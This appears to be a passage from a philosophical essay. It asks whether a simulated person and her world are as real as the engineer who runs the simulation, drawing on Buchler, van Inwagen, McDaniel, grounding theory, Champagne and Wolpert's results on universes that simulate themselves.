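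When someone asks whether a thing is real, Buchler asks in which order it prevails, and how. Cahoone (2016) gives the example of witches and whales in *American Realism, Objective Relativism, Columbia Naturalism, and Justus Buchler*. They are equally real, but witches belong to an order of historical fiction and whales to the order of zoology. People who say that witches aren't real usually mean that you couldn't catch one and dissect it. Buchler can agree, because witches don't prevail in the order of zoology. He objects only to the further claim that witches are therefore less real than whales.

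Buchler wrote about houses and poems, so applying his principle to a simulated person like Ruth extends it. In the order of her town, she is a postwoman with a lemon tree. In the order of the engineer's office, she is a process that uses memory and electricity. "Is Ruth real?" then becomes several questions with different answers. For example, she is on the payroll of a post office in her town, but not of any in the engineer's country.

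Parity doesn't mean that Ruth and the computer depend on each other equally. Buchler calls one complex strongly relevant to another if it helps determine what the other is, and weakly relevant if the other would keep its character without it. Gelber and Wallace illustrate this with a married couple, who are indispensable to each other as spouses but may be dispensable to each other's careers. The computer is strongly relevant to Ruth, but she is only weakly relevant to the computer, which could run a weather forecast tomorrow and still be the same machine. Buchler can fully describe this unequal relation without concluding that the computer is more real.

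It is less clear whether the postwoman and the process are one complex or two. Gelber and Wallace argue that no single insect can be unable to talk in the order of biology but able to talk in the order of fantasy, because that would be a contradiction about one trait. The insect in the fable therefore isn't the insect on the windowsill. Ruth weighs sixty kilograms in her town, and the process in the office doesn't. If "weighs" means the same thing in both places, Ruth and the process are two complexes, and the engineer who inspects the process isn't inspecting Ruth. If Chalmers is right that the word picks out different properties in the two places, there is no contradiction and they can be one.

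### Hamlet's toothache

The trouble with parity is that it also applies to Prince Hamlet. Brahinsky lists things that might be the play *Hamlet*: the book in your lap, the actors' script, tonight's performance and the lines in the director's memory. Each is a natural complex, as is the play, and all are equally real. The prince is a natural complex too, since Buchler includes fictional characters. Parity therefore makes Ruth as real as the engineer, as her defenders wanted, but it does the same for Hamlet, a mirage, and a sister whom the engineer wrongly believes Ruth to have. It doesn't support their further claim that Ruth's toothache is a reason to find her a dentist, since nobody thinks that about a toothache in a play.

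Ryder, a follower of Buchler, faces a version of this complaint when he considers the question "Does God exist?" On Buchler's principles the answer is yes, since God prevails at least in the orders of myth and symbol. Ryder grants that such answers don't fully satisfy the questioner. He therefore asks whether God prevails in the order of things that create from nothing, and argues that the answer is no. Before the creation, such a God would have been alone. But every complex has constituents that aren't identical with it, and has a place in some order besides itself, so no complex can be alone. Whether or not that argument succeeds, it shows that on Buchler's view a thing can be real without prevailing in every order. God is real on this view, but the claim that God made the world from nothing is false.

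A follower of Buchler can treat Ruth in the same way, by asking whether she prevails in the order of beings that feel pain. Hamlet doesn't, because nobody feels the grief that the play describes, unless the actor does. If a simulation of Ruth's brain is conscious, Ruth does prevail in that order. She and Hamlet then differ greatly, but not in how real they are.

That answer seems coherent, but it depends very little on parity. The principle rules out one argument against Ruth, that her pain is fainter or less serious because she is less real, but it doesn't help us find out whether she has any pain. Anyone who accepts it also can't count "Ruth is real" as a point in her favor, because on this view the engineer's daydreams are real too.

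You can also deny degrees of reality without accepting the rest of Buchler's system. In a 1999 article whose abstract appears in Corazzon's *Selected bibliography on Justus Buchler*, Kathleen Wallace argues that parity and the principle about orders serve different purposes, and that someone could accept parity alone. Most philosophers who now deny that reality comes in degrees reached that view through logic and have never used Buchler's orders.

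### Existing and being counted

In the standard logic that comes from Gottlob Frege and Bertrand Russell, the symbol ∃ ("there is") expresses existence. The philosopher W. V. Quine held that you are committed to the existence of whatever "there is" must range over for what you say to be true. On this view, numbers and tables are very different kinds of thing, but "there is" means the same in "there is a number" and "there is a table". Quine argued that Pegasus, if he existed, would be in space and time because he would be a winged horse, not because existing requires it.

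Peter van Inwagen is the best-known defender of this view today. He ties existence to number: to say that horses exist is to say that the number of horses isn't zero. In van Inwagen (2014), *Modes of Being and Quantification*, he also says exactly what he takes being to be. It is the property that x has when there is something identical to x:

$$\exists y\,(y = x)$$

Everything has this property, since everything is identical to itself. Nothing can have it more than something else does, because nothing is only slightly identical to itself. If being is this property, Ruth either has it fully or doesn't have it at all.

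Someone might reply that there are two kinds of existing, one for simulated people and one for everybody else, with a separate "there is" for each. Van Inwagen examines a similar proposal, which gives concrete things like mathematicians one mode of being and abstract things like mathematical problems another. He allows that logicians can make this work for many arguments that mention both, such as an argument that some mathematical problem is too hard for every mathematician. But the theory also says that everything exists in one of these two ways, and you need a general "there is" to say that, because the claim is about things of both kinds at once.

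The same applies to simulated people. "Everyone is either simulated or not" needs a general quantifier, and so does Bostrom's fraction, because its denominator includes both simulated and unsimulated people. In that general sense, Ruth and the engineer are two people, and neither counts as more of a person than the other.

This gives a cleaner result than Buchler's, but a conditional one. If Ruth exists, she exists in the same way as the engineer. It doesn't show that she exists, and a fictionalist will say that the number of postwomen in the computer is zero. It doesn't rule out Hamlet either. Van Inwagen believes that there are fictional characters, since critics say true things about them. He thinks that Hamlet exists as much as you do, but isn't a prince and has never grieved, because the play only ascribes these properties to him. So van Inwagen ends up close to Buchler's followers.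 On his view Hamlet and Ruth exist equally, if she exists at all, and the important question is which of them really has the toothache.

### Holes in the cheese

Kris McDaniel thinks the older philosophers were right. In *The Fragmentation of Being* (2017), McDaniel starts from the fact that there are many kinds of beings, such as stones, persons and perhaps numbers, and argues that there are also many kinds of *being*, and that some things have more being than others.

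McDaniel's favourite example is a hole in a piece of cheese. Van Inwagen would like to avoid believing in holes by saying only that the cheese is perforated. In an interview with Marshall, *The Fragmentation of Being*, McDaniel replies that this becomes hopeless once you want to say that there are as many holes in the cheese as crackers on a plate, but that some of the holes are bigger. Such sentences are often true, so there are holes. But McDaniel finds it hard to believe that a hole exists as fully as the cheese does. He says the same about shadows and the heaps of toys his children leave on the floor.

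To make this exact, he uses an idea from David Lewis, that some properties are more natural than others, meaning that they mark real divisions in the world. Having a mass of 135 kilograms is a fairly natural property. Having that mass *or* having been touched by Justin Bieber, one of McDaniel's examples, is not. McDaniel applies this to "there is" as well as to properties. The general "there is" ranges over everything, but he thinks some narrower ones, perhaps one for concrete things and one for abstract things, fit the structure of the world better. In a review of the book, Trogdon (2020), *Kris McDaniel, The Fragmentation of Being*, sets out the definitions that follow:

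- A thing exists to the degree that the most natural "there is" covering it is natural. (McDaniel prefers to run this the other way and define naturalness by degree of being.)
- A thing is fully real if some perfectly natural "there is" covers it.
- A thing is a "being by courtesy" if only the general "there is" covers it, and no perfectly natural one does. Holes and shadows are beings by courtesy.

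The engineer needs this view because it allows Ruth to exist but be less real. The engineer still has to show that she is less real. The comparison with holes doesn't show this, because a hole is a lack of cheese and Ruth consists of a great deal of activity.

McDaniel's own discussion of people makes things harder for the engineer, because he isn't sure that any of us are fully real. Eklund (2022) explains in *Who cares if we're not fully real?* that McDaniel looks for proof in the principle that only fully real things can have perfectly natural properties. On this principle, people are fully real if they have even one such property. McDaniel considers shapes, spatial relations and causal powers, but spends most time on the felt qualities of experience. He thinks the argument from these qualities could fail, because they may not be perfectly natural, or because the thing that has them may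 be a momentary stage of a person rather than the person.

If the argument works for the engineer, it works for Ruth too, provided that she is conscious. Chalmers holds that consciousness is something over and above the physical, which makes it a good candidate for a perfectly natural property. He also holds that a silicon copy of a brain has the same experiences as the original. Anyone who accepts both views and McDaniel's principle should say that Ruth is as fully real as the engineer. Her lemon tree may not be, because it has no experiences and its mass is only a number the program stores. If the argument fails, the engineer may be a being by courtesy, like Ruth. One of them could still be more real than the other, since beings by courtesy needn't all exist to the same degree. But to rank higher, the engineer would have to argue that a "there is" for living organisms fits the world better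 than one that also covers people made of computation. Someone who thinks minds need living bodies might accept that, but everyone else will see it as an assumption that the engineer is more real.

McDaniel thinks the ranking is important because if we are beings by courtesy, we don't matter. He argues that only fully real things are fit objects of attention, and that love and concern require attending to someone. Eklund answers that what deserves attention depends on your purpose. A parent who describes the basic structure of the world may not need to mention the children, but a parent who ignores them is still a bad parent. Eklund says Sherlock Holmes doesn't matter as we do because he has no interests, pleasures or pains, not because of his degree of being. This seems right, and it means that the engineer could be right about degrees of being and still have no excuse for ignoring Ruth's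 toothache.

There is also some doubt about how far McDaniel and van Inwagen really disagree. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *The Fragmentation of Being*, a review of McDaniel's book, points out that each side can define the other's terms. Its example uses abstract and concrete things, but simulated and unsimulated ones work equally well. McDaniel's side can start with two special quantifiers and define the general one from them:

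$$\exists x\,Fx \;=\; \exists_{\text{sim}}x\,Fx \;\lor\; \exists_{\text{unsim}}x\,Fx$$

Van Inwagen's side can start with the general one and define the special ones by adding a description:

$$\exists_{\text{sim}}x\,Fx \;=\; \exists x\,(Fx \land x \text{ is simulated})$$

Both sides then count the same people and agree about which of them are simulated. They disagree about which quantifier is basic, and so about which language describes the world better. The reviewer would grant that there are different modes of being, but finds it hard to see how a difference between two such languages could be a real metaphysical difference. Because McDaniel identifies degrees of being with degrees of naturalness, an opponent can also easily accept everything he says about Ruth except the word "real". Van Inwagen could agree that the circuits in the office are more fundamental than the postwoman and still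 say that there is a postwoman.

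## Does depending on a simulating computer make a world less real?

Ruth's town exists only because somebody in the engineer's universe built a computer and started a program, and it lasts only while some machine there keeps running. The engineer could end the town by pulling a plug, while the engineer's universe doesn't depend on Ruth's at all. Even someone who thinks that being real doesn't come in degrees may feel that Ruth's world exists only derivatively. *The Beginning and the End* (2013) argues this way about simulating an entire universe. However realistic the simulation was, it argues, its status would be that of the hardware's states, so it would remain a simulation and never become a "realization".

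Knowledge also seems to be one-sided. The engineer can look up the state of any neuron in Ruth's brain, but under the hypothesis discussed in *Universe creation on a computer*, people in a simulation could never detect the hardware by observation. This puts Ruth in a worse position, but it isn't a form of dependence on the computer, and the engineer could change it by writing a message in the sky over the town.

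Ruth's town does depend on the engineer's universe in four ways. Something there caused it, something there keeps it going, something there grounds it, and someone there can edit it or shut it down. These are easy to confuse because in Ruth's case they all involve the same office.

### A lunch hour

At noon on Monday the engineer pauses the program. At one the engineer copies the stored state of the town to a newer machine in the next room, clears the old one, and resumes the program. At two the engineer deletes Ruth's lemon tree.

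The engineer caused the town by writing and starting the program, and that work is finished. If the engineer died, a colleague could resume the program. Children depend on their parents in this way, and houses on their builders, and nobody thinks a house is less real because someone built it. Copying the town to the new machine only lengthens its causal history.

Being kept running is a different kind of dependence, since it can fail at any time. *The Relativity of Existence* (2012) describes a man called Bob who pauses a simulation to go out to lunch, and says most people agree that the simulated beings wouldn't detect any change. Likewise, if the engineer pauses the town from noon to one while Ruth is halfway through a word, she finishes it without noticing a gap. An hour passes on the engineer's clock but not on the town's clocks. So "the town exists only as long as a machine runs it"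 is a statement about the engineer's time. In the town's own time, the town exists at every moment, though there would be a last moment if the engineer never came back.

It is unclear whether Ruth existed during lunch. The computer still held a complete record of her, but nothing was happening in it, so if a person is a process, perhaps she didn't. Chess players used to adjourn long games overnight, and it is equally unclear whether a game exists while it is adjourned. But nobody concludes that an adjourned game was less of a game than one played in a single sitting.

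The engineer is dependent too, and would die within minutes without oxygen. But the engineer's oxygen comes from the engineer's own universe, while Ruth needs simulated air from hers and electricity from another. Moving her to the new machine also shows that she needs some computer but no particular one, just as the engineer needs oxygen but no particular molecule of it. Philosophers call this generic dependence.

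Ruth comes home to bare soil where the tree was, but she remembers the tree, and yesterday's lemons are still in the kitchen. To hide the edit, the engineer would have to alter the lemons, the neighbours' memories and any photographs of the yard, whereas a novelist can remove a tree by crossing out a sentence, without having to explain the lemons. Chalmers raises a similar difficulty about a simulation that contains only New York. People who return from a San Francisco that doesn't exist would need detailed memories of it, and supplying those would take a detailed model of San Francisco.

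Still, the engineer can do it, and could delete Ruth too. But people have power over real things as well. A farmer can dig up an orchard, and a dictator can flatten a town. The simulated town could also depend on the computer without anyone having power over it. Suppose the engineer seals the computer in a space probe with solar panels and launches it out of reach. Nobody could then edit the town or switch it off, but it would depend on the computer's chips exactly as before.

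The remaining kind of dependence is grounding. Before the pause, after the move and after the edit, everything true in the town was true in virtue of what some chips were doing at the time. If the objection has any force that wouldn't apply equally to children, hospital patients and orchards, that force has to come from grounding.

### What grounding is

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Metaphysical Grounding* introduces grounding as a constitutive rather than causal kind of determination, using the example of a labour strike. In the right circumstances, the strike consists in workers walking out and picketing, and is not a later effect of their doing so. Ruth's garden is similar, if Chalmers is right about what her words refer to. The soil's being wet consists in a high moisture value in the computer's memory, and is not a later effect of that value.

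The philosopher Jonathan Schaffer, in *On What Grounds What*, uses grounding to define two terms:

$$x \text{ is fundamental} \;\iff\; \text{nothing grounds } x$$

$$x \text{ is derivative} \;\iff\; \text{something grounds } x$$

Schaffer holds that nothing grounds itself, and that if one thing grounds another, the other doesn't ground it. Two universes that simulated each other would therefore be a problem for anyone who explains simulation as grounding. Grounding also passes along chains, so if particles ground the chips and the chips ground the town, the particles ground the town. Schaffer holds that every such chain ends in something fundamental.

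He doesn't define grounding, because he thinks all attempts to define it fail. One thing doesn't ground another just because the second couldn't exist without the first. For example, the set whose only member is Ruth exists if and only if she does, so neither could exist without the other. Yet the set exists because of Ruth, and she doesn't exist because of the set. The objection relies on grounding because grounding captures this difference in direction.

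Schaffer says that the fundamental things are all that God would need to create. If God made the engineer's universe, including the running computer, God wouldn't need to make Ruth's town separately. But God wouldn't need to make the engineer separately either, once the particles were in place.

The standard reply to the objection is that tables are derivative and still as real as anything. Schaffer thinks that tables, numbers and even fictional characters obviously exist, and that the interesting question is which things are fundamental. Chalmers relied on the same reply when he said that electrons and tables would still be real if we discovered bits underlying them.

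Schaffer also helps explain why the objection sounds right. In ordinary English, he says, people use "real" to mark several contrasts, including existent and non-existent, objective and subjective, and basic and derivative. Someone who says that Ruth's town isn't real, meaning that it is derivative, is right, but in that sense their own kitchen table isn't real either.

### Nothing over and above

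A critic can object that people who believe in grounding usually also say a grounded thing is "nothing over and above" its grounds. If the town is nothing over and above the chips, a complete list of what exists could include the chips and leave out the town and Ruth. It is then hard to see how Ruth could be as real as the engineer.

Solomyak (2022), in *A Puzzle for Realism about Ground*, describes a conflict between two requirements on grounded facts. A grounded fact must be distinct from the facts that ground it and hold in addition to them, since nothing explains itself, but it must also be nothing over and above them. This makes it unclear whether reality contains many levels of facts or only the bottom one. Kit Fine distinguishes what is merely the case from what is the case "in reality", which lets you say that there are tables, but that in reality there are only the fundamental things.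 If you insist that the tables are there in reality too, and mean something weighty by it, you seem to have made them something over and above their particles. Solomyak responds by denying that the many-level and single-level pictures disagree about the structure of the world, and by saying that facts can hold in different senses from different perspectives.

But none of this separates Ruth from the engineer. If only the bottom level exists in reality, then neither the postwoman, the engineer nor the computer does. That is a problem for anyone who objects that Ruth needs a computer. *Ground Grounded* uses New York as its example, arguing that the ultimate story of the universe can surely leave out the concept of a city. It can leave out simulated towns for the same reason.

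To do better, the critic has to say that Ruth is derivative in a worse way than the engineer. One suggestion is that particles *make up* a table, whereas chips only compute Ruth's town. The particles are where the table is, and their masses add up to the table's mass. The chips aren't where the town is, and they don't weigh what it weighs (except in the shifted sense of "weigh" that Chalmers gives to its inhabitants). So perhaps things inherit full reality from their parts but not from whatever computes them. I think this is the best version of the rejoinder because it names an actual difference, but that difference doesn't show that Ruth is less real. Strikes, companies and chess games are real, though they aren't made of parts in the way that tables are. To rank them below tables, the critic would need a reason that doesn't already assume that being made of parts is the better way to exist.

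The slogan "nothing over and above" may also be wrong. *Grounding and the Myth of Ontological Innocence* argues against the idea that a grounded thing adds nothing to a world that already contains its full grounds. Suppose two things have the same full grounds, but one has a feature that the other lacks. The shared grounds can't explain the difference, so some fact about one of the two must be basic, and a thing with basic facts of its own is an addition to the world.

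The voltages in Shagrir's gates carry out one program on one reading and a different program on another, so they may provide a case of two different things with the same full grounds. A computer built from these gates could use the same voltages to run two towns at once, with rain in one and sunshine in the other. A defender of the slogan would probably reply that the towns don't share their full grounds, because each rests on a different pattern in the voltages, and that seems fair. But if the argument against the slogan succeeds with some other case, the critic loses the premise that Ruth is nothing over and above the chips. If it fails, the same premise applies to the engineer's body.

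### Laws that somebody can override

The engineer's power to edit might matter less directly, by depriving the town of laws of its own. In a passage quoted in Drob's *Are you praying to a videogame God?* (2023), Bostrom compares people who run a simulation to gods and says they can interfere in the simulated world "even in ways that violate its physical laws".

Physicists state conservation laws for isolated systems. A pot of water gains energy on a lit stove without breaking any law, because the pot isn't isolated. The philosopher J. L. Mackie explained miracles in a similar way, taking laws to describe how the world works when nothing outside interferes with it. If that is what laws are, Ruth's universe can have a law that matter never vanishes, even though an edit removed a lemon tree at two o'clock on Monday. The edit would show only that her universe isn't isolated.

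This is harder to say if the engineer edits the program to halve the strength of gravity, since that changes what the town does when left alone. The town's laws then look more like Mendel's rules of inheritance, which hold because of how chromosomes behave and fail when chromosomes behave abnormally. No edit breaks a law of the engineer's physics. Ruth's laws are derivative, as her trees are, and they hold for as long as the program stays the same. An engineer who rewrote the rules every few seconds would leave the town with nothing that counts as a law, and with no trees either, since a tree has to go on behaving like one. So whether a simulated world has laws depends on what its operator does, and an operator who could interfere but never does leaves those laws intact.

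### A tiger and a hologram of a tiger

Champagne thinks even a simulation that nobody interferes with has only imitation regularities. He imagines an indoor film set of a small town, with a spotlight instead of a sun. A designer switches the light on and off to match real sunrises and sunsets to the minute. Someone on the set could discover the pattern and use it to predict the light, but the pattern exists because of the designer's decisions, not because of causes in the town.

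The engineer isn't much like the designer. If the designer oversleeps, the sun doesn't rise, but Ruth's sun rises whether or not the engineer comes to work. Champagne also argues that things inside the program don't really cause one another. Real causation, he says, is a relation between the cause and the effect themselves, but in a simulation the computer produces both and makes one look like the cause of the other. On this view, saying that a digital fist hits a digital face is like saying that your neighbour's house gets its electricity from yours, when both get it from the city.

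Events in a simulated world can affect one another even though a computer produces them all. When a simulated fist hits a simulated face, the processor works out the state of the face from the state of the fist, so without the fist the face wouldn't bruise. A film of a boxing match is different, because each frame is already on the disc and nothing in one frame affects the next. The computer is more like a telephone exchange, through which two people talking on the phone affect each other.

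Champagne also argues that the unsimulated world is older than any machine and, since every device eventually breaks down, will outlast them all. He proposes that reality is what "doesn't go away when you stop all machines". He adds that a brain in a vat needs sugar, which a simulated steak can't supply.

The steak is a problem for Neo because he has another body in the pod to feed, but Ruth has no other body. The engineer's universe is older than the computer, but the town's calendar isn't a continuation of the engineer's, and being younger doesn't make a thing less real. The test of stopping the machines seems too strict, because a patient whose heart can't beat without a pacemaker would fail it. The patient's body would still be there after the pacemaker stopped, but the engineer's computer would also still be there after the simulation stopped.

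The most interesting of the five arguments concerns categories. A Bengal tiger and a Siberian tiger belong to one larger kind, but a tiger and a hologram of a tiger don't, because the tiger is an animal and the hologram is a technological artifact. Champagne grants that nobody may be able to tell them apart for now, but denies that this matters. A woman who takes a pregnancy test on Monday and gets a positive result on Tuesday was already pregnant on Monday, and in the same way it is already settled whether the thing in front of you is a tiger. This is a good objection to the claim that a simulated thing is real because it looks real, but Chalmers doesn't argue that way.

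A defender of parity can agree that Ruth's tree is an artifact and the engineer's trees aren't, but question whether that makes her tree less real. A whale isn't a fish, to use one of Champagne's own comparisons, and it is no less real for that. Being an artifact also doesn't always keep a thing out of a natural kind. A factory-made diamond is a diamond, with the same crystal structure as a mined one. The hologram fails to be a tiger because it has no blood, bones or appetite, and not merely because somebody made it. Ruth's tree is somewhere between the diamond and the hologram, since in a detailed simulation it has sap and roots that do what sap and roots do. Whether that is enough to make it a tree depends on whether a tree is whatever plays the role of one, an old question to which Champagne's taxonomy presupposes an answer.

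The argument is weakest when applied to Ruth. If she is conscious, she is someone, and being manufactured doesn't seem to stop someone from being a person. Someone who grew from an embryo that technicians assembled atom by atom, for example, would be a person. Champagne could insist that "real" means "not simulated on a computer", a definition he quotes with approval. Ruth then wouldn't be real, but calling her unreal would only repeat that she is simulated.

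### A world that God keeps going

People thought about dependent worlds long before computers existed. In the *Summa Theologiae*, Thomas Aquinas contrasts a builder, whose house remains after he leaves, with the sun, which lights the air only while it shines. He held that God keeps creatures in existence as the sun keeps the air lit. Descartes argued in the Third Meditation that preserving a thing from one moment to the next takes as much power as creating it afresh. A computer simulating the town comes close to literally creating it afresh, since at every step it works out the town's next state and writes it into memory.

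In Ruth's case, the two roles are split between the engineer, who like the builder can leave, and the machine, which is like the sun. Nothing in her situation corresponds to a God who fills both roles, for the engineer as well as for Ruth.

Aquinas thought that created things are real even though they depend on God for their existence, and that they act on one another by powers of their own. The eleventh-century theologian al-Ghazali questioned such powers. He argued that we have no reason to think fire burns cotton, because God could make the cotton burn when the fire touches it, and we would see just what we see now. Champagne's complaint about the digital fist is similar, but al-Ghazali was talking about the ordinary world, and he didn't conclude that there was no cotton.

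Some philosophers went further and gave dependent things a lower grade of being. Plato wrote that the Form of the good gives other things "their very existence and essence", in the translation that Schaffer quotes, and ranked those things beneath it. Augustine says in the *Confessions* that the things below God neither altogether are nor altogether are not. They exist because they come from God, but they fall short because they aren't what God is, and only what stays unchanged truly is. His ranking therefore rests on changeability and not on dependence alone. If dependence alone lowered a thing's grade, Aquinas's lit air would be less than fully lit. Augustine's lower grade includes everything God made, so the engineer and Ruth both belong to it.

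Ruth is worse off than Aquinas's creatures in one way, because what sustains her world is less reliable. Descartes thought that the laws of motion were secure because God doesn't change, but an engineer can lose interest in a simulation. Drob notes that even an afterlife in a simulation wouldn't be true immortality, since it would last only as long as the engineers were willing and the base computer worked. Drob also argues that a creator of this sort might be no more than a clever teenager with a video game, and might live in a simulation too. Such a being deserves no worship, and any being that deserved to be called God would have to be the foundation of every world, simulated or not. If there is such a God, then Ruth and the engineer both depend on it, though Ruth does so by way of a computer.

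### What rests on what

If chips ground Ruth's town, then the town exists, because only things that exist have grounds, just as only things that happen have causes. So the town's dependence on the computer can't be used as an objection to equal existence. Anyone who denies that the town exists has to go back to fictionalism, and a fictionalist can't object that the town depends on the computer, because on that view there is no town.

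The objection does show that the two universes aren't equally fundamental. Electrons in the engineer's universe ground the chips, and the chips ground the electrons in Ruth's town. The town's electrons are therefore derivative in a way that the engineer's aren't, and nothing the town's physicists could discover would reverse that order.

It is less clear that Ruth is less fundamental than the engineer. The engineer caused her town but doesn't ground it, since the chips would run the simulation just as well if the engineer were dead. Schaffer's ordering ranks two things only if one grounds the other, and neither Ruth nor the engineer grounds the other. His definition of grounding also provides no way to count layers, so it doesn't support the natural thought that Ruth is further from the bottom because her neurons rest on a program and the engineer's don't. On his own view, the only fundamental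 thing is the whole cosmos, and the engineer, the chips and Ruth all derive from it.

Consciousness may be an exception to the ranking of the two universes. If Chalmers is right that it is something over and above the physical, then the chips don't ground Ruth's toothache, just as neurons don't ground the engineer's headache. In both cases, laws of nature connect the experience with the physical process. Ruth's pain might then not be derivative, even though her tooth would be.

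The objection doesn't refute equal kind or equal worth unless the critic adds a premise. To deny equal kind, the critic has to add that nothing with an artificial origin, or nothing that rests on computation, can be a person. To deny equal worth, the critic has to add that less fundamental things matter less. Chalmers makes a small concession on this second point. He thinks that life in a simulated world would be roughly, but not necessarily exactly, as good as life in a matching unsimulated one, because unsimulated worlds may gain some value from "nature or fundamentality". But that concession is about how good a life is, not how much the person living it counts.

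## Do simulating and simulated universes always form a hierarchy?

The chips in the engineer's office ground everything in Ruth's town, and nothing in the town grounds the chips, so the engineer's universe is more fundamental. Most discussions of simulation assume that simulating and simulated universes are always ordered this way. The usual picture is Kipping's family tree, with a base universe at the top.

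Each level is also supposed to have less computing power than the one above it. If Ruth's neighbours build a computer and simulate a village, the engineer's machine has to do all the work of their computer as well as run the rest of the town. According to *Do we live in a [quantum] simulation?* (2022), the top-level computer has to supply the resources for every simulation below it. Eventually there will be a level whose inhabitants can't simulate anybody. The physicist Sean Carroll sees a puzzle in this. If the simulations multiply at each level, most people live on the last level, where nobody can run any, but the argument began by assuming that people like us can.

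The same 2022 work concludes that no computer, however powerful, could simulate the universe it is in, because it would have to simulate itself simulating itself, without end.

David Wolpert of the Santa Fe Institute disputes both claims. In *What computer science has to say about the simulation hypothesis* (2024), published in the *Journal of Physics: Complexity* in November 2025, he proves that under certain assumptions a universe can simulate itself, and two universes can each simulate the other. If simulation can run in both directions, it may be a mistake to think of the simulating universe as the higher one, depending on what Wolpert means by a universe and by simulating one.

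### A universe with a computer in it

A Turing machine is a simple imaginary computer. It has an endless tape divided into squares, a head that reads and writes one square at a time, and a finite list of rules for what to write, which way to move and when to stop. It is slow, but it can compute anything that an ordinary computer can. A function is computable if some Turing machine stops with the right answer for every input. Some functions aren't computable. For example, Alan Turing showed that no Turing machine can correctly determine, for every program, whether it will ever stop.

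Some Turing machines are universal. If you give one of these a description of any other Turing machine and its input, it produces the same output as that machine would. A laptop would be universal if you could add more memory whenever it ran out.

Wolpert divides a universe V into a computer, N, and everything else, W, which he calls its environment. The environment has a finite number of possible states, and the computer's memory can grow without limit. Time passes in steps. The laws of the universe are a function g, which takes the starting states of the environment and the computer and gives their states after t steps:

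$$g(t,w_0,n_0)=(w_t,n_t)$$

The engineer is part of w, and whatever is in the machine's memory is n.

Wolpert's results depend on two assumptions about such a universe. The first, the physical Church-Turing thesis, holds if g is computable, so that a Turing machine could work out the universe's future from its present. The second, the reverse thesis, holds if the universe's computer can do whatever any Turing machine can do. Wolpert doesn't claim that either is true of our universe. According to *Limits to Computational Acceleration Imposed by Quantum Field Theory and Quantum Gravity* (2026), each physical theory has its own version of the Church-Turing thesis, which may be true for one theory and false for another. *Provability vs. Execution* (2025) argues against the view that undecidable questions in physics already show that no algorithm could simulate our universe. It says that showing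 this would require evidence that nature must solve an uncomputable problem to get from one moment to the next, and that nobody has such evidence.

Now let V be the engineer's universe and V′ be Ruth's. Choose any starting state for Ruth's universe and any number of steps Δt′. V simulates V′ if, whatever you choose, there is a way to set up the engineer's computer (η) and its surroundings (ω) so that by some time τ the memory holds the state of Ruth's universe after Δt′ steps, and keeps holding it:

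$$g(t,\omega,\eta)_N=\langle g'(\Delta t',w_0',n_0')\rangle\quad\text{for all }t\ge\tau$$

The subscript N picks out the computer's part of the state, and the angle brackets mean that a single string of symbols describes Ruth's whole universe. Wolpert normally also requires that a Turing machine can compute η, ω and τ from your choices.

This requires less than the engineer's program does. The computer has to produce one future state but doesn't have to go through the states in between, so a program with a shortcut to Ruth's evening could skip her afternoon. Wolpert also defines a version in which the computer outputs a series of states, and he says his results hold for it with minor changes.

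Read literally, the definition also counts some things that don't compute as simulators. For example, a universe's "computer" could be an endless notebook that just keeps whatever is in it. The notebook would simulate Ruth's universe if the set-up η were the answer itself, since it would then hold the right state for ever. The definition allows this because Ruth's universe is computable, so a Turing machine can work out the answer. As with Putnam's stone, all the computation is in the pairing. Wolpert's stricter "pristine" version of the reverse thesis rules this out. It requires the machine to start with only the program and take in the data from its surroundings, so the machine has to work out the answer itself. He uses this version to prove that a universe can simulate itself.

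### How a universe could simulate itself

Wolpert's simulation lemma is that a universe satisfying the reverse thesis can simulate any universe satisfying the Church-Turing thesis. The proof is that if Ruth's universe is computable, some Turing machine computes its future, and the engineer's computer can run that machine.

It doesn't immediately follow that a universe satisfying both theses can simulate itself. To simulate Ruth's universe, the engineer loads the computer with a description of how that universe starts. If the engineer tries this with the engineer's own universe, the starting state includes the computer and everything in its memory, so the description has to include the program that contains the description. The engineer therefore needs a program that correctly simulates a universe in which that same program is loaded, and the lemma doesn't guarantee that there is one.

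The logician Stephen Kleene's second recursion theorem shows that programs can use their own text. A program can't contain a quotation of itself, because the quotation would be as long as the whole program. But it can contain instructions for rebuilding its text. Suppose we want a program to do some job Q that requires both data x and the program's own text. We can construct one as follows.

1. For any program t, let S(t) be the program that takes in data x and runs t on t's own text together with x. Turning t into S(t) is a mechanical task.
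2. Write a program k that takes in a text t and data x, builds S(t), and does job Q with S(t) and x.
3. Run S(k). By step 1, it runs k on k's own text. By step 2, k then builds S(k) and does the job with it. But S(k) is the program we are running, so it is doing the job with its own text.

If we call this program e, and write T<sup>e</sup>(x) for its output when given x, then

$$T^{e}(x)=Q(x,e)$$

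In Wolpert's proof, the job is to work out the state of the whole universe after Δt steps, given the state of the environment and the text of the program in the computer. A program can do this because the universe is computable. Kleene's theorem therefore gives us a program n\* such that

$$T^{n^*}(w_0)=g(\Delta t,w_0,n^*)$$

The left side is what the program outputs when it reads the state of its environment. The right side is the actual state, Δt steps later, of a universe that started with that environment and this program in its computer. The engineer can load n\* and run it, and the universe then simulates itself. The same program works for every starting state of the environment, though a different Δt generally needs a different program.

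The engineer would still have to know the complete laws of the universe to write n\*. *Strong Determinism vs. Computability* (1994) discusses a related distinction, which it traces to John von Neumann. A finite system can use a description of itself supplied by an outside agent to simulate itself, but in general it can't get such a description by inspecting itself. So Wolpert's lemma shows that there is a program for the engineer to run, but not that anyone inside the universe could discover which one.

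### Why the answer always comes late

The engineer can't use self-simulation to find out what will happen this afternoon. Suppose that by three o'clock the computer had finished working out the state of the whole universe at three. Once it has finished, it just holds the answer. So at three its memory would contain a full description of the universe at three, including a full description of that memory:

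$$n_{\Delta t}=\langle w_{\Delta t},n_{\Delta t}\rangle$$

On Wolpert's assumptions about how to code the description, a string that describes the environment and the memory together is longer than the contents of the memory alone, so to hold that string at three o'clock the memory would have to be longer than itself. By five o'clock this problem is gone, because the memory can have grown enough to hold everything it held at three along with a description of the rest of the universe.

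*Diagonalizing Through the $\omega$-Chain* (2026) gives a related result for machines with limited resources. If a device has a time limit and takes longer to simulate a step than to perform one, it can't simulate itself within that limit. This doesn't depend on how the device works, so it also applies to circuits of fixed depth.

The delay also explains why the computer doesn't get stuck in an endless regress. Suppose it needs ten steps to simulate each step of the universe. After a thousand steps, the simulated universe has reached step 100. The computer inside it has simulated ten steps of a further universe, and the computer inside that one has simulated one step. No deeper simulation has completed a step yet. As long as each universe runs behind the one containing it, there are only finitely many levels at any time.

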